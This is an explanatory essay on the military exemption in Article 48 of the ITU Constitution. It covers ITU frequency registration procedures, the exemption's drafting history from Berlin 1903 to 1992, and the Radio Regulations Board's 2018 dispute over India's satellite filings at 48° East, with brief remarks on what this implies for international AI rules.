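# The military exemption in Article 48 of the ITU Constitution and what it implies for AI rules

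## The ITU, its radio rules and the register of frequencies

Article 48 of the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) lets states run their military radio installations largely outside international radio rules. The ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, based in Geneva. *ITU meeting in Qatar to address digital opportunities and challenges* (O'Grady, 2026) puts its membership at 194 states. Its three sectors deal with radio, technical standards and telecommunications in developing countries. Companies and other organisations can join a sector and take part in its work, but only states vote at the conferences that make binding rules.

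### The treaties and how they bind states

The ITU Constitution is the organisation's basic treaty. States adopted it in Geneva in 1992, and it entered into force on 1 July 1994. A second treaty, the Convention, sets out details of how the organisation works, such as the duties of its officials and the procedure for arbitration. A third set of rules, the Administrative Regulations, consists of the International Telecommunication Regulations and the Radio Regulations. The Radio Regulations govern the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. If the texts conflict, the Constitution prevails over the Convention, and both prevail over the Administrative Regulations. A conference that revises the Radio Regulations therefore cannot remove a freedom that the Constitution grants.

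A state must ratify the Constitution and the Convention together, in a single instrument, which also commits it to the Administrative Regulations that conferences had adopted before the Constitution was signed. A later revision of the Regulations binds a state that notifies its consent. A state that has signed the revision but not notified its consent applies it provisionally, unless it objected when signing. If a state stays silent for thirty-six months after the revision enters into force, it is treated as having consented. States can also attach reservations when they sign.

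Under Article 6 of the Constitution, a state must follow all of these texts at every station it sets up or operates that carries international services or could cause harmful interference abroad. It must also make private operators follow them. The only exception is for services exempt under Article 48.

### Why radio needs international rules

If two neighbouring countries each license a station on 100 MHz, a receiver in a border town picks up both signals, because radio waves do not stop at the frontier. Reception of the wanted station depends on how much stronger its signal is than the other. Engineers express the margin a service needs as a protection ratio, in decibels. A ratio of 20 decibels means that the wanted signal must arrive with a hundred times the power of the unwanted one (10 × log₁₀ 100 = 20). If it arrives with only four times the power, the margin is about 6 decibels and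 reception fails.

The first country could double its transmitter's power. That would improve reception by 3 decibels for its own listeners and worsen it by the same amount for listeners across the border, and the second country could then do the same. Neither regulator has authority over the other's transmitter, so the only lasting remedy is an agreement on who uses which frequency, where and at what power. Satellites make the problem worse, because one satellite can cover dozens of countries.

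The agreement takes the form of the Table of Frequency Allocations in the current Radio Regulations, which the Dutch government reproduces as ITU's *Radioreglement 1979* (2023). The table divides the spectrum into bands and opens each band to particular services, such as broadcasting, radar or satellite links. Each entry is called an allocation. A frequency assignment is an authorisation from a national administration (the government department that carries out the state's ITU obligations) for one station to use one frequency under stated conditions. States make these assignments, and the ITU, which issues no licences itself, examines and records the ones that matter internationally.

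The Regulations prohibit harmful interference. They tolerate interference that stays within set technical limits, and two administrations may agree between themselves to accept more. Interference with radionavigation or another safety service is harmful if it endangers the functioning of that service. Interference with any other radio service is harmful if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a service operating in accordance with the Radio Regulations, so a non-safety station that ignores the rules has little ground for complaint. The definition does not depend on intent, so a faulty amplifier and a deliberate jammer can both cause harmful interference. Article 45 of the Constitution applies the prohibition to all stations, "whatever their purpose".

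### One satellite filing from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to operate a communications satellite in geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so appears fixed in the sky. Its government's administration must file for it with the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU staff who examine filings, because the company cannot file with the ITU itself.

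The administration's first filing depends on the frequencies. *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination* (2024), a set of ITU seminar slides, distinguishes two approaches. In some bands, states have planned the use of orbit and spectrum in advance to provide equitable access. In the others, the ITU deals with requirements as they arise. For networks outside the planned bands that need no negotiation with other states, the administration sends a general description for advance publication, at most seven years before the planned start of use. Other states then have four months to comment. Advance publication used to come first for every satellite network. For a geostationary satellite like this one, the administration now skips that step and starts with a request for coordination, which contains the network's technical details.

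Suppose the Bureau receives a complete request on 1 March 2027. It checks that the planned use fits the Table of Frequency Allocations, works out which other administrations the satellite might affect, and has four months, until 1 July, to publish the request in its circular. Those administrations then have another four months, until 1 November, to agree or object. An objector must supply information on its own assignments that justifies the objection, and should suggest a solution if it can. If an administration fails to answer, the filing state can ask the Bureau to seek a reply. If the administration still hasn't answered after one request and one reminder (45 days in all), the Regulations treat it as having promised not to complain of interference from the new satellite and not to cause the satellite any.

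Governments then bargain over power levels, beam coverage and frequencies, often with their satellite operators involved. This can take years and can bankrupt a company. Buzdugan (2010) describes the start-up ProtoStar, which went into bankruptcy proceedings in 2009 as a direct result of trouble coordinating the frequencies of one of its satellites. ProtoStar had found it easier to raise millions from investors than to secure usable frequencies and an orbital position.

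The administration next notifies the Bureau of the assignments and asks it to record them, no earlier than three years before use begins. According to an ITU circular, the Bureau returns any notification that was not preceded by a coordination request. Otherwise it checks again that the assignments fit the table, and then whether the administration has completed coordination with every state that required it. If some negotiations have failed, the Bureau calculates whether harmful interference is likely. If the result is unfavourable, the Bureau returns the notice, but the administration can resubmit it and insist that the assignment be recorded. The Bureau must then record it and note whose objections remain. The new user must stop at once if it causes harmful interference to the assignments on which those objections were based.

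The satellite must come into use within seven years of the date on which the Bureau received the complete coordination request, which here means by 1 March 2034. To count as in use, a geostationary satellite able to transmit or receive on the assigned frequency must stay at the notified position for 90 days without a break, and the administration must report this to the Bureau within the next 30 days. If the satellite in the example arrives on 1 June 2032, the 90 days run out at the end of August. If none arrives by the deadline, the Bureau warns the administration and then cancels the assignment. The rule exists to stop states from holding scarce orbital positions indefinitely with filings alone.

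Administrations file this paperwork to have their assignments recorded in the Master International Frequency Register, or Master Register. An assignment that the Bureau records there, after finding that it conforms to the Table and the other rules, gains what the Regulations call international recognition. This means that other administrations must take it into account when they make their own assignments, to avoid harmful interference to it. In bands that require coordination, the assignment's standing also depends on how the coordination went. A state may also have an assignment that breaks the Table recorded, but only for information, and only if it undertakes to operate the station on a non-interference basis. If the station causes harmful interference to one that conforms, the state must end the interference as soon as it learns of it.

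Recognition can also lapse after recording. If an administration suspends use of a recorded satellite assignment for more than six months, it must tell the Bureau, and it has at most three years from the suspension to resume. The Bureau can also start an inquiry under provision No. 13.6, the main check on whether the register reflects actual use. It can do so when it has reliable information that a recorded assignment never came into use, has fallen out of use, or operates with characteristics other than those notified. The Bureau then asks the administration for clarification and must give its reason for asking. If the administration does not reply within three months, the Bureau sends two reminders, each allowing another month. If it still has not replied, or if it disputes the Bureau's conclusion, the case goes to the Radio Regulations Board, and the entry stays in effect until the Board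 decides.

The procedure assumes that the Bureau has a government to write to. In ITU's *Satellite applications*, the Bureau describes a satellite that was launched into geostationary orbit and operated without coordination or information on any associated filing. The Bureau said it was "extremely concerned and alarmed". No administration was responsible for the satellite, so the Bureau had nobody to send an interference complaint to.

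### Who decides what

The Bureau does most of the daily work. It examines filings, keeps the Master Register and helps states with interference they cannot resolve between themselves. The administrations involved first contact each other directly. A state that learns that one of its stations may be causing harmful interference must acknowledge the message as soon as possible, though doing so does not admit responsibility. If the interference affects a safety service, the state must also investigate promptly and take any necessary remedial action. If the interference continues, the affected state can bring in the Bureau, which helps to identify the source, seeks the other government's cooperation and prepares a report with draft recommendations.

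That report goes to the Radio Regulations Board, whose twelve members are elected by region, work part-time and normally meet three times a year. The Constitution caps the Board at twelve members or 6 per cent of the ITU's membership, whichever is greater, and 6 per cent of 194 is just under twelve. Members serve as independent experts, take no instructions from governments and stay out of decisions that directly concern their own administration. The Board also hears appeals against the Bureau's findings and approves the Rules of Procedure, the detailed guidelines the Bureau uses to apply the Radio Regulations. According to the ITU, the Board tries to decide unanimously and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. Its sessions are closed, but it publishes a summary of its decisions within days.

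A state that loses before the Board can appeal to the next World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC). The WRC normally meets every three to four years, mainly to revise the Radio Regulations. The last one, WRC-23, met in Dubai in 2023, and the resulting edition of the Regulations took effect on 1 January 2025 (ITU, 2024). All WRC decisions must conform to the Constitution.

Only the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's supreme body, can amend the Constitution. It meets every four years, sets policy and financial limits, and elects the Secretary-General, the head of the Bureau and the members of the Board. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the accredited delegations with the right to vote, and it takes effect only among states that ratify it. The latest conference ran in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge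 digital divide* (2026). *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists support for international AI standards and best practices among the priorities agreed by the 179 states that took part.

None of these bodies can fine a state or otherwise penalise it for breaking the radio rules. The ITU says the Board "cannot impose sanctions or other measures". The one penalty in the Constitution is for unpaid dues. A state whose arrears reach two years' contributions loses its vote. States can take a dispute over the treaties to arbitration, and an optional protocol makes settlement compulsory among those that have joined it. Beyond that, the ITU's strongest enforcement tool is the Master Register. The Board can cancel an entry, and the assignment then loses its claim to protection, but the transmitter can stay on the air. Compliance depends on nearly every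 state having stations that it wants others to leave undisturbed.

These arrangements matter for artificial intelligence because some people have proposed making binding AI rules through the ITU. Its Constitution already shows how member states treat military equipment when they write binding rules there for a technology that both soldiers and civilians use.

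## What Article 48 says and where its wording came from

Article 48, "Installations for National Defence Services", is the last article in the Constitution's chapter on radio. It consists of three short provisions, Nos. 202, 203 and 204. The article imposes a duty to avoid harmful interference, along with other duties, but it softens all of them. A common summary, that armed forces may use radio as they please provided they avoid harmful interference, therefore omits the other duties and overstates the one on interference.

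### The three provisions

No. 202 of the ITU Constitution reads: "Member States retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations." The word "retain" implies that states had this freedom before they joined and kept it, so they don't have to apply for it. The article sets no form or deadline for claiming the freedom and requires no list of exempt stations. The freedom covers only radio, so the ordinary rules would apply to a navy's undersea cable if it carried an international service.

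No. 203 begins with "Nevertheless". Military installations "must, so far as possible", follow the rules on four subjects:

- giving assistance in case of distress
- measures to prevent harmful interference
- types of emission, meaning the technical form of the signal, such as radar pulses or a voice channel
- the frequencies to use, which depend on the service the installation performs

Under the last of these, a military radar should, if possible, work in a band that the Table of Frequency Allocations opens to radar. The English text calls the rules on distress and interference "statutory provisions", which is an odd phrase in a treaty. The phrase presumably means the ITU's own rules, since nothing else in the article concerns national law.

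The list in No. 203 leaves out most of the procedures a government must follow for a civil satellite operator, including notifying assignments to the Bureau, bringing them into use by a deadline and answering the Bureau's questions. A state can therefore argue that its military stations are exempt from these duties. Whether they are also exempt from coordination is less clear, because the text supports two readings. Coordination is meant to prevent harmful interference, so it could count among the "measures to be taken" to that end, and military stations would then have to go through it where possible. A defence ministry would answer that No. 203 covers how an installation operates, not negotiations between governments before it starts transmitting.

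Under No. 204, military installations that carry public correspondence or take part in other services covered by the Administrative Regulations must "in general" follow the same rules as everyone else for that part of their work. Public correspondence means traffic, such as telephone calls, that a station must accept because it is open to the public. The reference to other services is harder to interpret. The Radio Regulations govern almost every use of radio, including radar, so on a literal reading No. 204 would apply to nearly every military station and leave little of the freedom in No. 202. It fits the article better to read No. 204 as applying only when a military installation takes part in a service that civilians also use, such as broadcasting or guiding civil aircraft.

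### How Article 6 builds in the exemption

Article 6 sets out the general duty to obey ITU rules. The sentence that imposes it on a state's own stations, No. 37, also makes an exception for "services exempted from these obligations in accordance with the provisions of Article 48".

Because the exception is part of the duty, a state that relies on Article 48 can say that the rule never applied to the station, without admitting a breach and then excusing it. A neighbour with a complaint must then show that the station is not military, or that No. 203 or No. 204 covers the case.

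The exception extends only as far as Article 48 allows, and Article 48 includes the duties in Nos. 203 and 204. ITU's *Report from the Radio Regulations Board* (2022), written for that year's Plenipotentiary Conference, reads the two articles together in this way and concludes that the freedom in No. 202 is not a "complete and definitive derogation" from the Administrative Regulations. The Board cannot amend the Constitution or give a binding interpretation of it, but the wording supports this reading.

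Articles 6 and 48 do not match exactly. Article 6 exempts "services" while Article 48 frees "installations", which makes a difference when one installation provides several services. The exception in Article 6 also appears only in the sentence about stations that states set up or operate themselves, and not in No. 38, which obliges states to impose the rules on the operators they authorise. If an army rents capacity on a company's satellite, the wording of No. 38 suggests that the government must still hold the company to the rules. The government could reply that No. 202 covers military radio installations regardless of who runs them.

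Two other articles seem to contradict the exemption. Article 45 forbids harmful interference by all stations, "whatever their purpose", and Article 46 obliges radio stations to accept distress calls "with absolute priority". Neither mentions an exception for the military. It is therefore unclear whether a warship must meet these duties in full or only the weaker version in Article 48.

Military installations are probably bound by the softened duties in No. 203 rather than the full duties in Articles 45 and 46. No. 37 lifts the obligation to follow "this Constitution" as well as the Regulations, and both articles are part of the Constitution. Lawyers also usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one, and No. 203 is the specific rule for military installations. If Article 45 bound them in full, there would be little point in telling them to prevent interference only so far as possible.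 The best counterargument is that Article 45 concerns the result and No. 203 the methods. On that view, an army has some leeway over which precautions it takes, but it may not cause harmful interference. This would at least explain why the drafters wrote "whatever their purpose" in Article 45.

### How much the qualifiers weaken the duties

The phrase "so far as possible" still leaves states with a duty, because the verb is "must". A state that could easily have complied with No. 203 but did not has broken it, though it is hard to decide what counts as possible.

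Suppose a submarine on patrol picks up a distress call from a fishing boat. The crew can reply, but doing so would reveal the submarine's position. If "so far as possible" means physically possible, the crew must answer. If it means possible without defeating the installation's military purpose, they may stay silent. No. 187 of the Constitution uses the same phrase in requiring states to operate international channels by the best proven methods. That provision has nothing to do with defence, which favours the physical reading. But No. 202 provides for "entire freedom", which would mean little to a navy that had to comply whenever it physically could.

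The qualifier weakens some of the four duties more than others. A defence ministry chooses a radar's band and type of emission years before the radar enters service, so it has plenty of time to consult the Table. It will sometimes have a good technical reason to depart from the Table, but it can rarely claim to have been caught by surprise. Distress and interference arise during operations, when a commander may have minutes to decide and an adversary may be listening. Deliberate jamming is an extreme case because its purpose is to interfere.

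"In general", by contrast, makes compliance the normal practice but permits exceptions even when compliance is possible. A military station that carries public telephone calls could occasionally depart from a rule and still comply "in general", but not if it ignored the rules every day. The article gives no test for the cases in between.

Article 48 also does not appoint anyone to judge whether a state has done enough to prevent interference. The state that operates the installation decides first, and it alone knows what the equipment can do. A neighbour can measure the interference but usually cannot tell whether a filter or another frequency would have stopped it, because the technical details are secret. The neighbour can negotiate or go to arbitration under Article 56. The Bureau and the Board were little help after the 2015 World Radiocommunication Conference concluded that they could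 not request information once a state had explicitly invoked Article 48. In practice, the state with the transmitter has usually judged its own compliance, limited by the general rule that states must perform treaties in good faith and by its interest in having neighbours take the same care.

### Words the Constitution does not define

The Constitution's annex does not define "military" or "installation", the two words on which the scope of No. 202 depends, although it defines harmful interference, public correspondence, telegram and telephony.

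A station could be military because of who owns it, who operates it, who uses it or what it is for. A tank's radio is military by all four tests, but a satellite that a company owns and an army uses meets only some of them, as does an army transmitter that relays civilian flood warnings. It is also unclear whether the stations of coast guards and intelligence agencies are military, since some countries place these bodies under the defence ministry and others do not.

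"Installation" could mean a whole satellite or a single transmitter on it. A satellite may carry a dozen transmitters, some for the army and some for paying customers. If the whole satellite is one installation, whether it counts as military depends on the mix, but if each transmitter is an installation, the satellite is partly military and partly civil.

The annex does define "government telecommunications", a separate category that covers messages from heads of state, ministers, diplomats, commanders-in-chief of military forces and certain UN officials, and replies to them. Under Article 41, these messages can have priority over other traffic on request. A general's call over a commercial network may qualify for priority, but that does not make the network a military installation.

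### Three stations

A frigate's search radar, used to look for aircraft, sends and receives radio waves, belongs to the navy and serves a military purpose. It is therefore military on every test, and No. 202 applies. Suppose the frigate is exercising near a foreign port and the radar's pulses disrupt the port's radar. No. 203 requires the crew to change frequency, or switch the beam off as it sweeps past the port, if they can do so without spoiling the exercise. If the frigate is tracking an incoming missile, the government can plausibly say that neither step is possible. The distress duty hardly affects the radar, which cannot receive a voice call, but it does affect the radios on the bridge.

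A defence ministry might own a satellite, use half of its transmitters for army traffic and lease the rest to a commercial television broadcaster. No. 204 was written for this kind of mixed use. It treats the satellite as a military installation that takes part in a regulated service, and it requires the television side to follow the broadcasting rules "in general". On this reading, a mixed-use satellite keeps its exemption, but more of the rules apply to it.

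The Board took a stricter position in its report, asking the 2022 conference to confirm that states cannot invoke Article 48 for frequency assignments that non-military installations use, or that military and non-military installations share. The test would then apply to each assignment, so the army's own frequencies would stay exempt but the broadcaster's would not. A frequency that carried both army data and television would lose the exemption entirely, whereas under No. 204 it would have been bound only "in general". The Board's position is easier to administer, because the Bureau's register lists assignments and does not record an installation's overall character, but it has less support in the wording of Article 48. The conference later responded with Resolution 216.

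The police are part of the government, but in most countries they are not military, so Article 48 does not exempt their radios. If their transmitters could cause harmful interference in a neighbouring country, the state must apply the Radio Regulations to them in full. It may not have to do so for a low-power network 300 kilometres from the nearest border, because No. 37 covers only stations that carry international services or could cause harmful interference abroad. The same limit applies to civilian radios, such as a taxi company's. Forces such as the French Gendarmerie and the Italian Carabinieri, which have military status and do police work, are a harder case. Their governments could claim the exemption because the forces are military, and neighbouring countries could object that they are doing police work. The Constitution does not specify whether status or function prevails.

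### The Berlin debate of 1903

The exemption is older than the ITU's role in radio. In August 1903 Germany invited eight other governments to Berlin to discuss wireless telegraphy, then used mainly to reach ships at sea. Germany objected to the Marconi company's agreement with Lloyd's, under which Lloyd's coast stations did not answer ships with rival equipment. It wanted stations to exchange messages whatever system they used. In its draft, the German government exempted stations "exclusively intended for communication with ships of war" and asked whether these should at least help ships in danger.

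G. R. Neilson's translation of the minutes, *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), records the debate on 12 August. Captain Heath of the Royal Navy proposed to exempt all naval and military stations and communications. The Russian delegate Osadschy wanted to also exempt every other government station that had a special purpose and was not open to the public. The American general Greely supported Osadschy because the Russian wording was the broadest proposed.

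The delegates gave several reasons. Bordelongue, the head of the French delegation, argued that the conference had met to regulate public messages between coast stations and ships, and so should not limit the military or naval rights of states. He added that a station that carried no public messages had no duties under such a treaty. Admiral Grillo of Italy was willing to accept the German draft because it gave each government the most freedom. The president, Sydow, proposed excluding war completely, since every state would naturally keep its freedom of action in wartime. None of them argued that military stations were harmless to other users.

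Captain Bonomo del Casale of the Italian navy explained to the conference how warships could disrupt coast stations. He described two coast stations about 130 miles apart, exchanging messages while a squadron lies at anchor near one of them. If the ships signal to each other on nearly the same wavelength, or with far more power than the short distance needs, he said, the station near them almost certainly cannot read the other's messages. He proposed letting each nation make its own rules for warships and military coast stations, provided that these did not disrupt international communications.

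Germany then proposed that exempt stations should still have to avoid disturbing others in peacetime. France, Spain, Italy, Hungary and Russia agreed, but Britain did not. Heath preferred special arrangements between the governments concerned. His colleague Lamb thought the duty unnecessary because states would undoubtedly respect the international service and it was not in their own interest to disrupt it. Everyone accepted a duty to help ships in distress.

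Germany's side won, and the final protocol of 13 August, reprinted in Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), exempted state stations "not open to general telegraphic service" from everything except the articles on distress and interference. Britain recorded a reservation about applying the interference rule to those stations. The protocol was not binding, because the delegates were only making proposals to their governments, but its basic design of military freedom with duties on distress and interference has lasted.

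### From Berlin 1906 to the Constitution of 1992

Twenty-seven countries signed a binding convention in Berlin on 3 November 1906. The US Navy Department's Bureau of Equipment published it as *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907). Article 21 preserved the "entire liberty" of governments over installations outside the convention's main scope, "especially naval and military installations". The French phrase, "entière liberté", could equally be translated as "entire freedom". Britain signed, although Article 21 subjected naval stations to the interference rule that British delegates had resisted in 1903.

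Why it gave way is unclear. The American ambassador, Tower, reported 101 amendments and a fierce quarrel over the Marconi contracts but did not explain Article 21 (*Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*, 1906). The recorded reasons are for the 1903 draft, and attributing them to everyone who signed in 1906 would be guesswork.

Before the next conference, in London in 1912, governments circulated proposals for changing the convention. The US Government Printing Office's *International Radio Telegraph Convention of Berlin* (1912) prints them article by article and shows none under Article 21. The Belgian Congo did ask for rules on stations that link fixed points on land. The conference instead added such stations to the exemption, alongside naval and military ones, according to the text His Majesty's Stationery Office published as *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913). These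 stations still had duties on distress and interference, and those handling messages between points on land could not refuse to communicate with another fixed station because of its equipment. The conference also extended the distress duty from calls by ships to calls "whencesoever they may come".

The table sets these two conventions beside the present text.

| | Berlin 1906 | London 1912 | Constitution of 1992 |
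|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt stations | Those outside the public ship-to-shore service, "especially naval and military" | The same, with links between fixed points named as well | "Military radio installations" |
| Distress calls | Absolute priority | Absolute priority | Assistance "so far as possible" |
| Interference | Avoid "as far as possible" | Avoid "as far as possible" | Preventive measures "so far as possible" |
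| Emission types and frequencies | No duty | No duty | Follow the rules "so far as possible" |
| When carrying public messages | Follow the rules on transmission and rates | Follow the rules on transmission and accounting | Follow the service rules "in general" |

Most of the changes in the last column appear to date from the Washington convention of 1927, which softened the distress duty and added the rules on wave types and frequencies. The Madrid *International Telecommunication Convention* (1932) replaced the Telegraph Union with the ITU and carried the exemption into the new organisation's basic treaty. The post-war conventions, the last in Nairobi in 1982, applied it to the military radio installations of a state's army, naval and air forces. The Constitution of 1992 replaced the Nairobi convention and dropped the mention of the three forces. The ITU marks later amendments in the margin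 of the Constitution. In Article 48, No. 202 has one mark, from 1998, and Nos. 203 and 204 have none.

The exemption now covers fewer stations than it did in 1906, but it frees them from more obligations. The 1906 Berlin convention exempted police transmitters with no public traffic as well as naval stations, while today's exemption covers only military stations. The earlier exemption mainly freed navies from commercial rules, such as those on tariffs and on accepting messages from rival systems. Warships still had the same duties on distress and interference as passenger liners. The interference rule applied "as far as possible" to all stations, and the distress rule applied to all of them without qualification. Since then, states have made the interference rule strict for civil stations but not for military ones, and have loosened the distress rule for military stations alone.

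The Constitution has never defined "military", and the change also explains why that has become a problem. In 1906 "naval and military" was an example of the stations outside the public service, so a government could keep its liberty over a transmitter without proving that it was military. Once states had removed the wider category, a station was exempt only if it was military.

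## How invoking Article 48 stops an ITU inquiry

When the ITU asks a government to show that a satellite uses its recorded frequencies, the government can reply that Article 48 applies. The Bureau then drops the inquiry, and the frequency assignments stay in the Master Register. India kept four satellite filings this way, although Bureau staff said public information showed no satellite at the position between 2011 and 2017.

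### How an inquiry ends without Article 48

The Bureau makes these inquiries under No. 13.6 of the Radio Regulations, and a government that cannot show use may lose its entry. The Board decided three such cases in July 2018, and ITU's *Minutes of the 78th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2018) indicate what proof it expected.

South Korea did not answer the Bureau's questions about two networks named COMS, or either of two reminders. After almost no discussion, the Board cancelled all the assignments of one network and several bands of the other.

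The United States did answer about two Intelsat filings at 31.5° West, but only several months after a reminder, once Intelsat had moved another satellite to the position. It gave the Board no evidence that the assignments had been in use over the three years before 26 September 2017. Some members wanted to leave the matter to the next WRC, partly because the assignments now supported important maritime services. The Board still decided to cancel them, but delayed the cancellation until the last day of that conference so that the United States could appeal first.

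China kept its entry. The Bureau had found no evidence that a Chinese network at 77° East was in use between July 2013 and December 2016. China replied with evidence of its satellite's position in 2014 and 2015 and a plan of its operations in orbit. The satellite appeared to have moved between 77° and 80° East eight times in three years. But the Board accepted that the satellite had never left 77° East for more than six months at a time, so China had not needed to report a suspension.

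Vallet, the head of the Bureau's space services department, told the Board that the Bureau usually looks back about three years, the longest suspension the rules allow. Facts from further back are hard to confirm.

A state that invokes Article 48 supplies no such evidence. According to ITU's *Minutes of the 79th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2018), the Bureau said in a letter of 8 March 2018 that it does not continue an inquiry under No. 13.6 once the state that made the filing has invoked the article. The state's entry stays in the register, and other governments must still take it into account.

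Strelets, a member of the Board, said in 2018 that governments invoked Article 48 only when they faced an inquiry, not when they first filed. A government can therefore treat a network as ordinary for years, with all the rights that follow from registration, and declare it military when the Bureau asks for proof.

### What the 2012 and 2015 conferences decided

Both WRC-12 and WRC-15 discussed Article 48. Board members later referred to a WRC-12 decision without describing it, and Strelets said that both conferences had clearly explained to the Bureau what to do. WRC-15 made its decision by approving an annex to its Document 416, and the Bureau sent the text to governments in ITU's *WRC-15 decisions included in the minutes of plenary meetings* (2016).

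Section 3.2.4.3 of the annex deals with satellite assignments for which governments had made "a direct or indirect reference" to Article 48. The conference noted that the article covers only military radio installations, so a station does not qualify merely because a government uses it. It told the Bureau to treat an answer to a No. 13.6 inquiry as a reference to Article 48 only if the government had explicitly invoked the article. A government that replied only that its satellite served official purposes would still have to prove that the assignment was in use.

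The conference also decided that a station could be eligible regardless of its class or the service it provided. The Bureau therefore can't reject an invocation just because the register lists the station as, for example, a television broadcasting satellite. This makes invocations harder to check, because the class of station is one of the register's few clues to a network's purpose.

The rule against further questions after a state explicitly invokes Article 48 comes from the ITU Radio Regulations Board's understanding of what the conference concluded. The published decision contains no such rule. According to the *Minutes of the 77th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2018), the member Ito recalled that states had to invoke the article explicitly and that, once they had, "their word was final". The Board took the same view in its 2022 report.

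Members who knew the 2015 conference may have relied on its debate as well as the text. But the text would also fit a narrower rule, under which explicitly invoking Article 48 would establish that an assignment is military, but the Bureau could still ask whether it is in use. In a general passage on No. 13.6 in the same annex, the conference expected governments to answer inquiries as completely as practicable and the Bureau to follow up partial replies.

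François Rancy, then Director of the Bureau, reminded the Board in March 2018 that, according to the ITU's Legal Adviser, a WRC's plenary decisions rank below the Radio Regulations. If so, a plenary decision cannot override No. 13.6, which is part of the Regulations. A bar on questions has to follow from Article 48 itself, and governments disagree about how much it exempts.

### India's four filings at 48° East

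The filings INSAT-2(48), INSAT-2M(48), INSAT-2T(48) and INSAT-EK48R share a position above the Indian Ocean, off Somalia. Sakamoto, of the Bureau's space services department, told the Board that in 2013 the Bureau had indications that no satellite was at that position and asked India to clarify. India had met all the requirements when it registered the assignments and had never asked to suspend them. India replied by invoking Article 48. The Bureau took the matter no further and reported the invocation to WRC-15.

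Germany learned of the halted inquiry only in 2017. Its regulator had exchanged letters with India about the networks that summer, and on 27 September it asked the Bureau to clarify their status. The Bureau replied that it had asked India the same question in 2013 and had dropped the inquiry when India invoked Article 48.

Germany wrote again in January 2018. It argued that the assignments had lapsed long before India invoked the article, that India had brought at most some of them into use, and that information on the Indian administration's own website did not suggest military or national defence use. In February it sent more material to support the last point. The Bureau replied that it could not change its course of action, and it put the case on the Board's agenda for March.

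Two more governments wrote in support just before the meeting. France's letter, *Submission by the Administration of France on the application of Article 48* (ITU, 2018), backs Germany in a few lines and argues that the article should apply only to military installations, not to commercial or other non-military ones. Norway's letter alleged outright abuse, according to Board member Kibe's summary. Both letters came in late, so the Board considered them for information only. The trade press soon covered the dispute. Space Intel Report's *ITU Article 48* page lists an article of 18 April 2018 on how three European governments had accused India of breaking the rules on orbital slots.

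The accounts differ on when use stopped. Sakamoto told the Board that, according to public information, no satellite had been associated with the filings between 2011 and 2017, although there had been satellites before and after. Germany gave two dates in a letter of 9 July 2018, available in Spanish as ITU's *Comunicación de la Administración de Alemania relativa a la aplicación del Artículo* (2018). It said the filings had been idle for more than two years by 2013, which would put the last use in 2011 or earlier. It also said it had shown empirically that the assignments had been out of use since at least December 2012.

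These dates are compatible, since "at least" allows for an earlier end, but they imply different expiry dates for the filings. Germany argued that the filings should already have expired when India invoked the article, because the rules then allowed a gap in use of no more than two years. If use ended in early 2011, the two years ran out in 2013. If it ended only in December 2012, the filings were valid until December 2014, and India invoked the article in time. Germany's claim therefore depends on the earlier date, but the evidence Germany called empirical supports the later one.

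The sources also differ on when India first invoked Article 48, but it was almost certainly in 2013, the year given in both Sakamoto's account and Germany's letter. According to the minutes, Vallet said that Article 48 had been invoked only after the gap of 2011 to 2017, but the Bureau could hardly have reported an invocation to WRC-15 if India had first made it in 2017.

### The Board's debate in March 2018

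No member faulted the Bureau for stopping its inquiry in 2013. The disagreement was over whether anyone could now ask India a further question.

Wilson, the vice-chairman, was the firmest opponent. She thought that the 2015 conference had answered the Board's questions about Article 48, and that the Bureau and the Board could do little once a government had invoked it. Germany and India could talk to each other if they wished. She warned against setting a precedent that would force governments that had invoked the article to hand over information whenever a rival challenged them. She also doubted that the gap mattered, because a satellite was now operating and the Board could not cancel a working network retroactively.

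Magenta said there could be solid grounds for questioning India if Germany or another state had suffered interference at 48° East, but an apparent contradiction on a website was not enough. Strelets wanted proper proof, such as commercial contracts for leasing satellite capacity, and found it "somewhat unsavoury" that Germany had complained so long after the event. But he thought that if India used even a small part of a band for public services, the Bureau should investigate that part under No. 13.6.

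Vallet corrected him on the delay, saying that Germany could not have objected sooner because the ITU did not make invocations public. He suggested that the Board might instruct the Bureau to publish them all. He added that official websites might not prove anything, but they were official enough to justify further investigation if they raised doubts.

Jeanty, Koffi, Khairov and Hoan all favoured asking India to clarify. Jeanty feared that governments could invoke Article 48 too easily. Khairov said a state might use it to hoard positions and frequencies it was not using. Bessi, the chairman, questioned whether the Bureau should have to stop an investigation simply because a government had invoked the article, and whether a government could tell the ITU one thing and publish another. Kibe agreed that the Board could ask India, but saw nothing more it could do if India gave the same answer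 again.

Ito's position was the most awkward. He argued that a state could not invoke Article 48 if no satellite had operated for a long period. But he also said that the Board could not cancel the filings even if India admitted the gap, because that would be retroactive, and that it could do nothing if India simply confirmed its earlier statement. He still thought it was useful to raise the issue, if only to show that the second and third provisions of the article had no effect in practice.

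He had particular reason to say this about the third, No. 204, which generally requires a military installation that takes part in a civil service to follow the civil rules. Ito said that states regularly invoked the first provision, No. 202, but that nobody ever invoked No. 204. Because No. 204 imposes a duty, whereas No. 202 gives a state a freedom it can claim, the state with the installation has no reason to mention No. 204. Someone else has to raise it, and other governments could not do so while they did not know that the state had invoked Article 48. Ito thought No. 204 might fit India's filings well, because some of the bands might be for satellite broadcasting, which implies a public audience.

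Rancy listed questions that a future conference might settle, including what "in general" means, how far invoking Article 48 exempts a state from the Radio Regulations, and at what stage a state may invoke it. He presumed that an invocation should not apply retroactively. Strelets thought that Article 48 did not exempt governments from the rules on technical characteristics, coordination and deadlines, and that the ITU should cancel filings that broke them. If he was right, a military satellite that stayed away from its orbital position too long would lose its entry like any other. But No. 203 does not list deadlines among the rules that military installations must try to follow, and the Bureau could not enforce a deadline without asking when the satellite had been in position.

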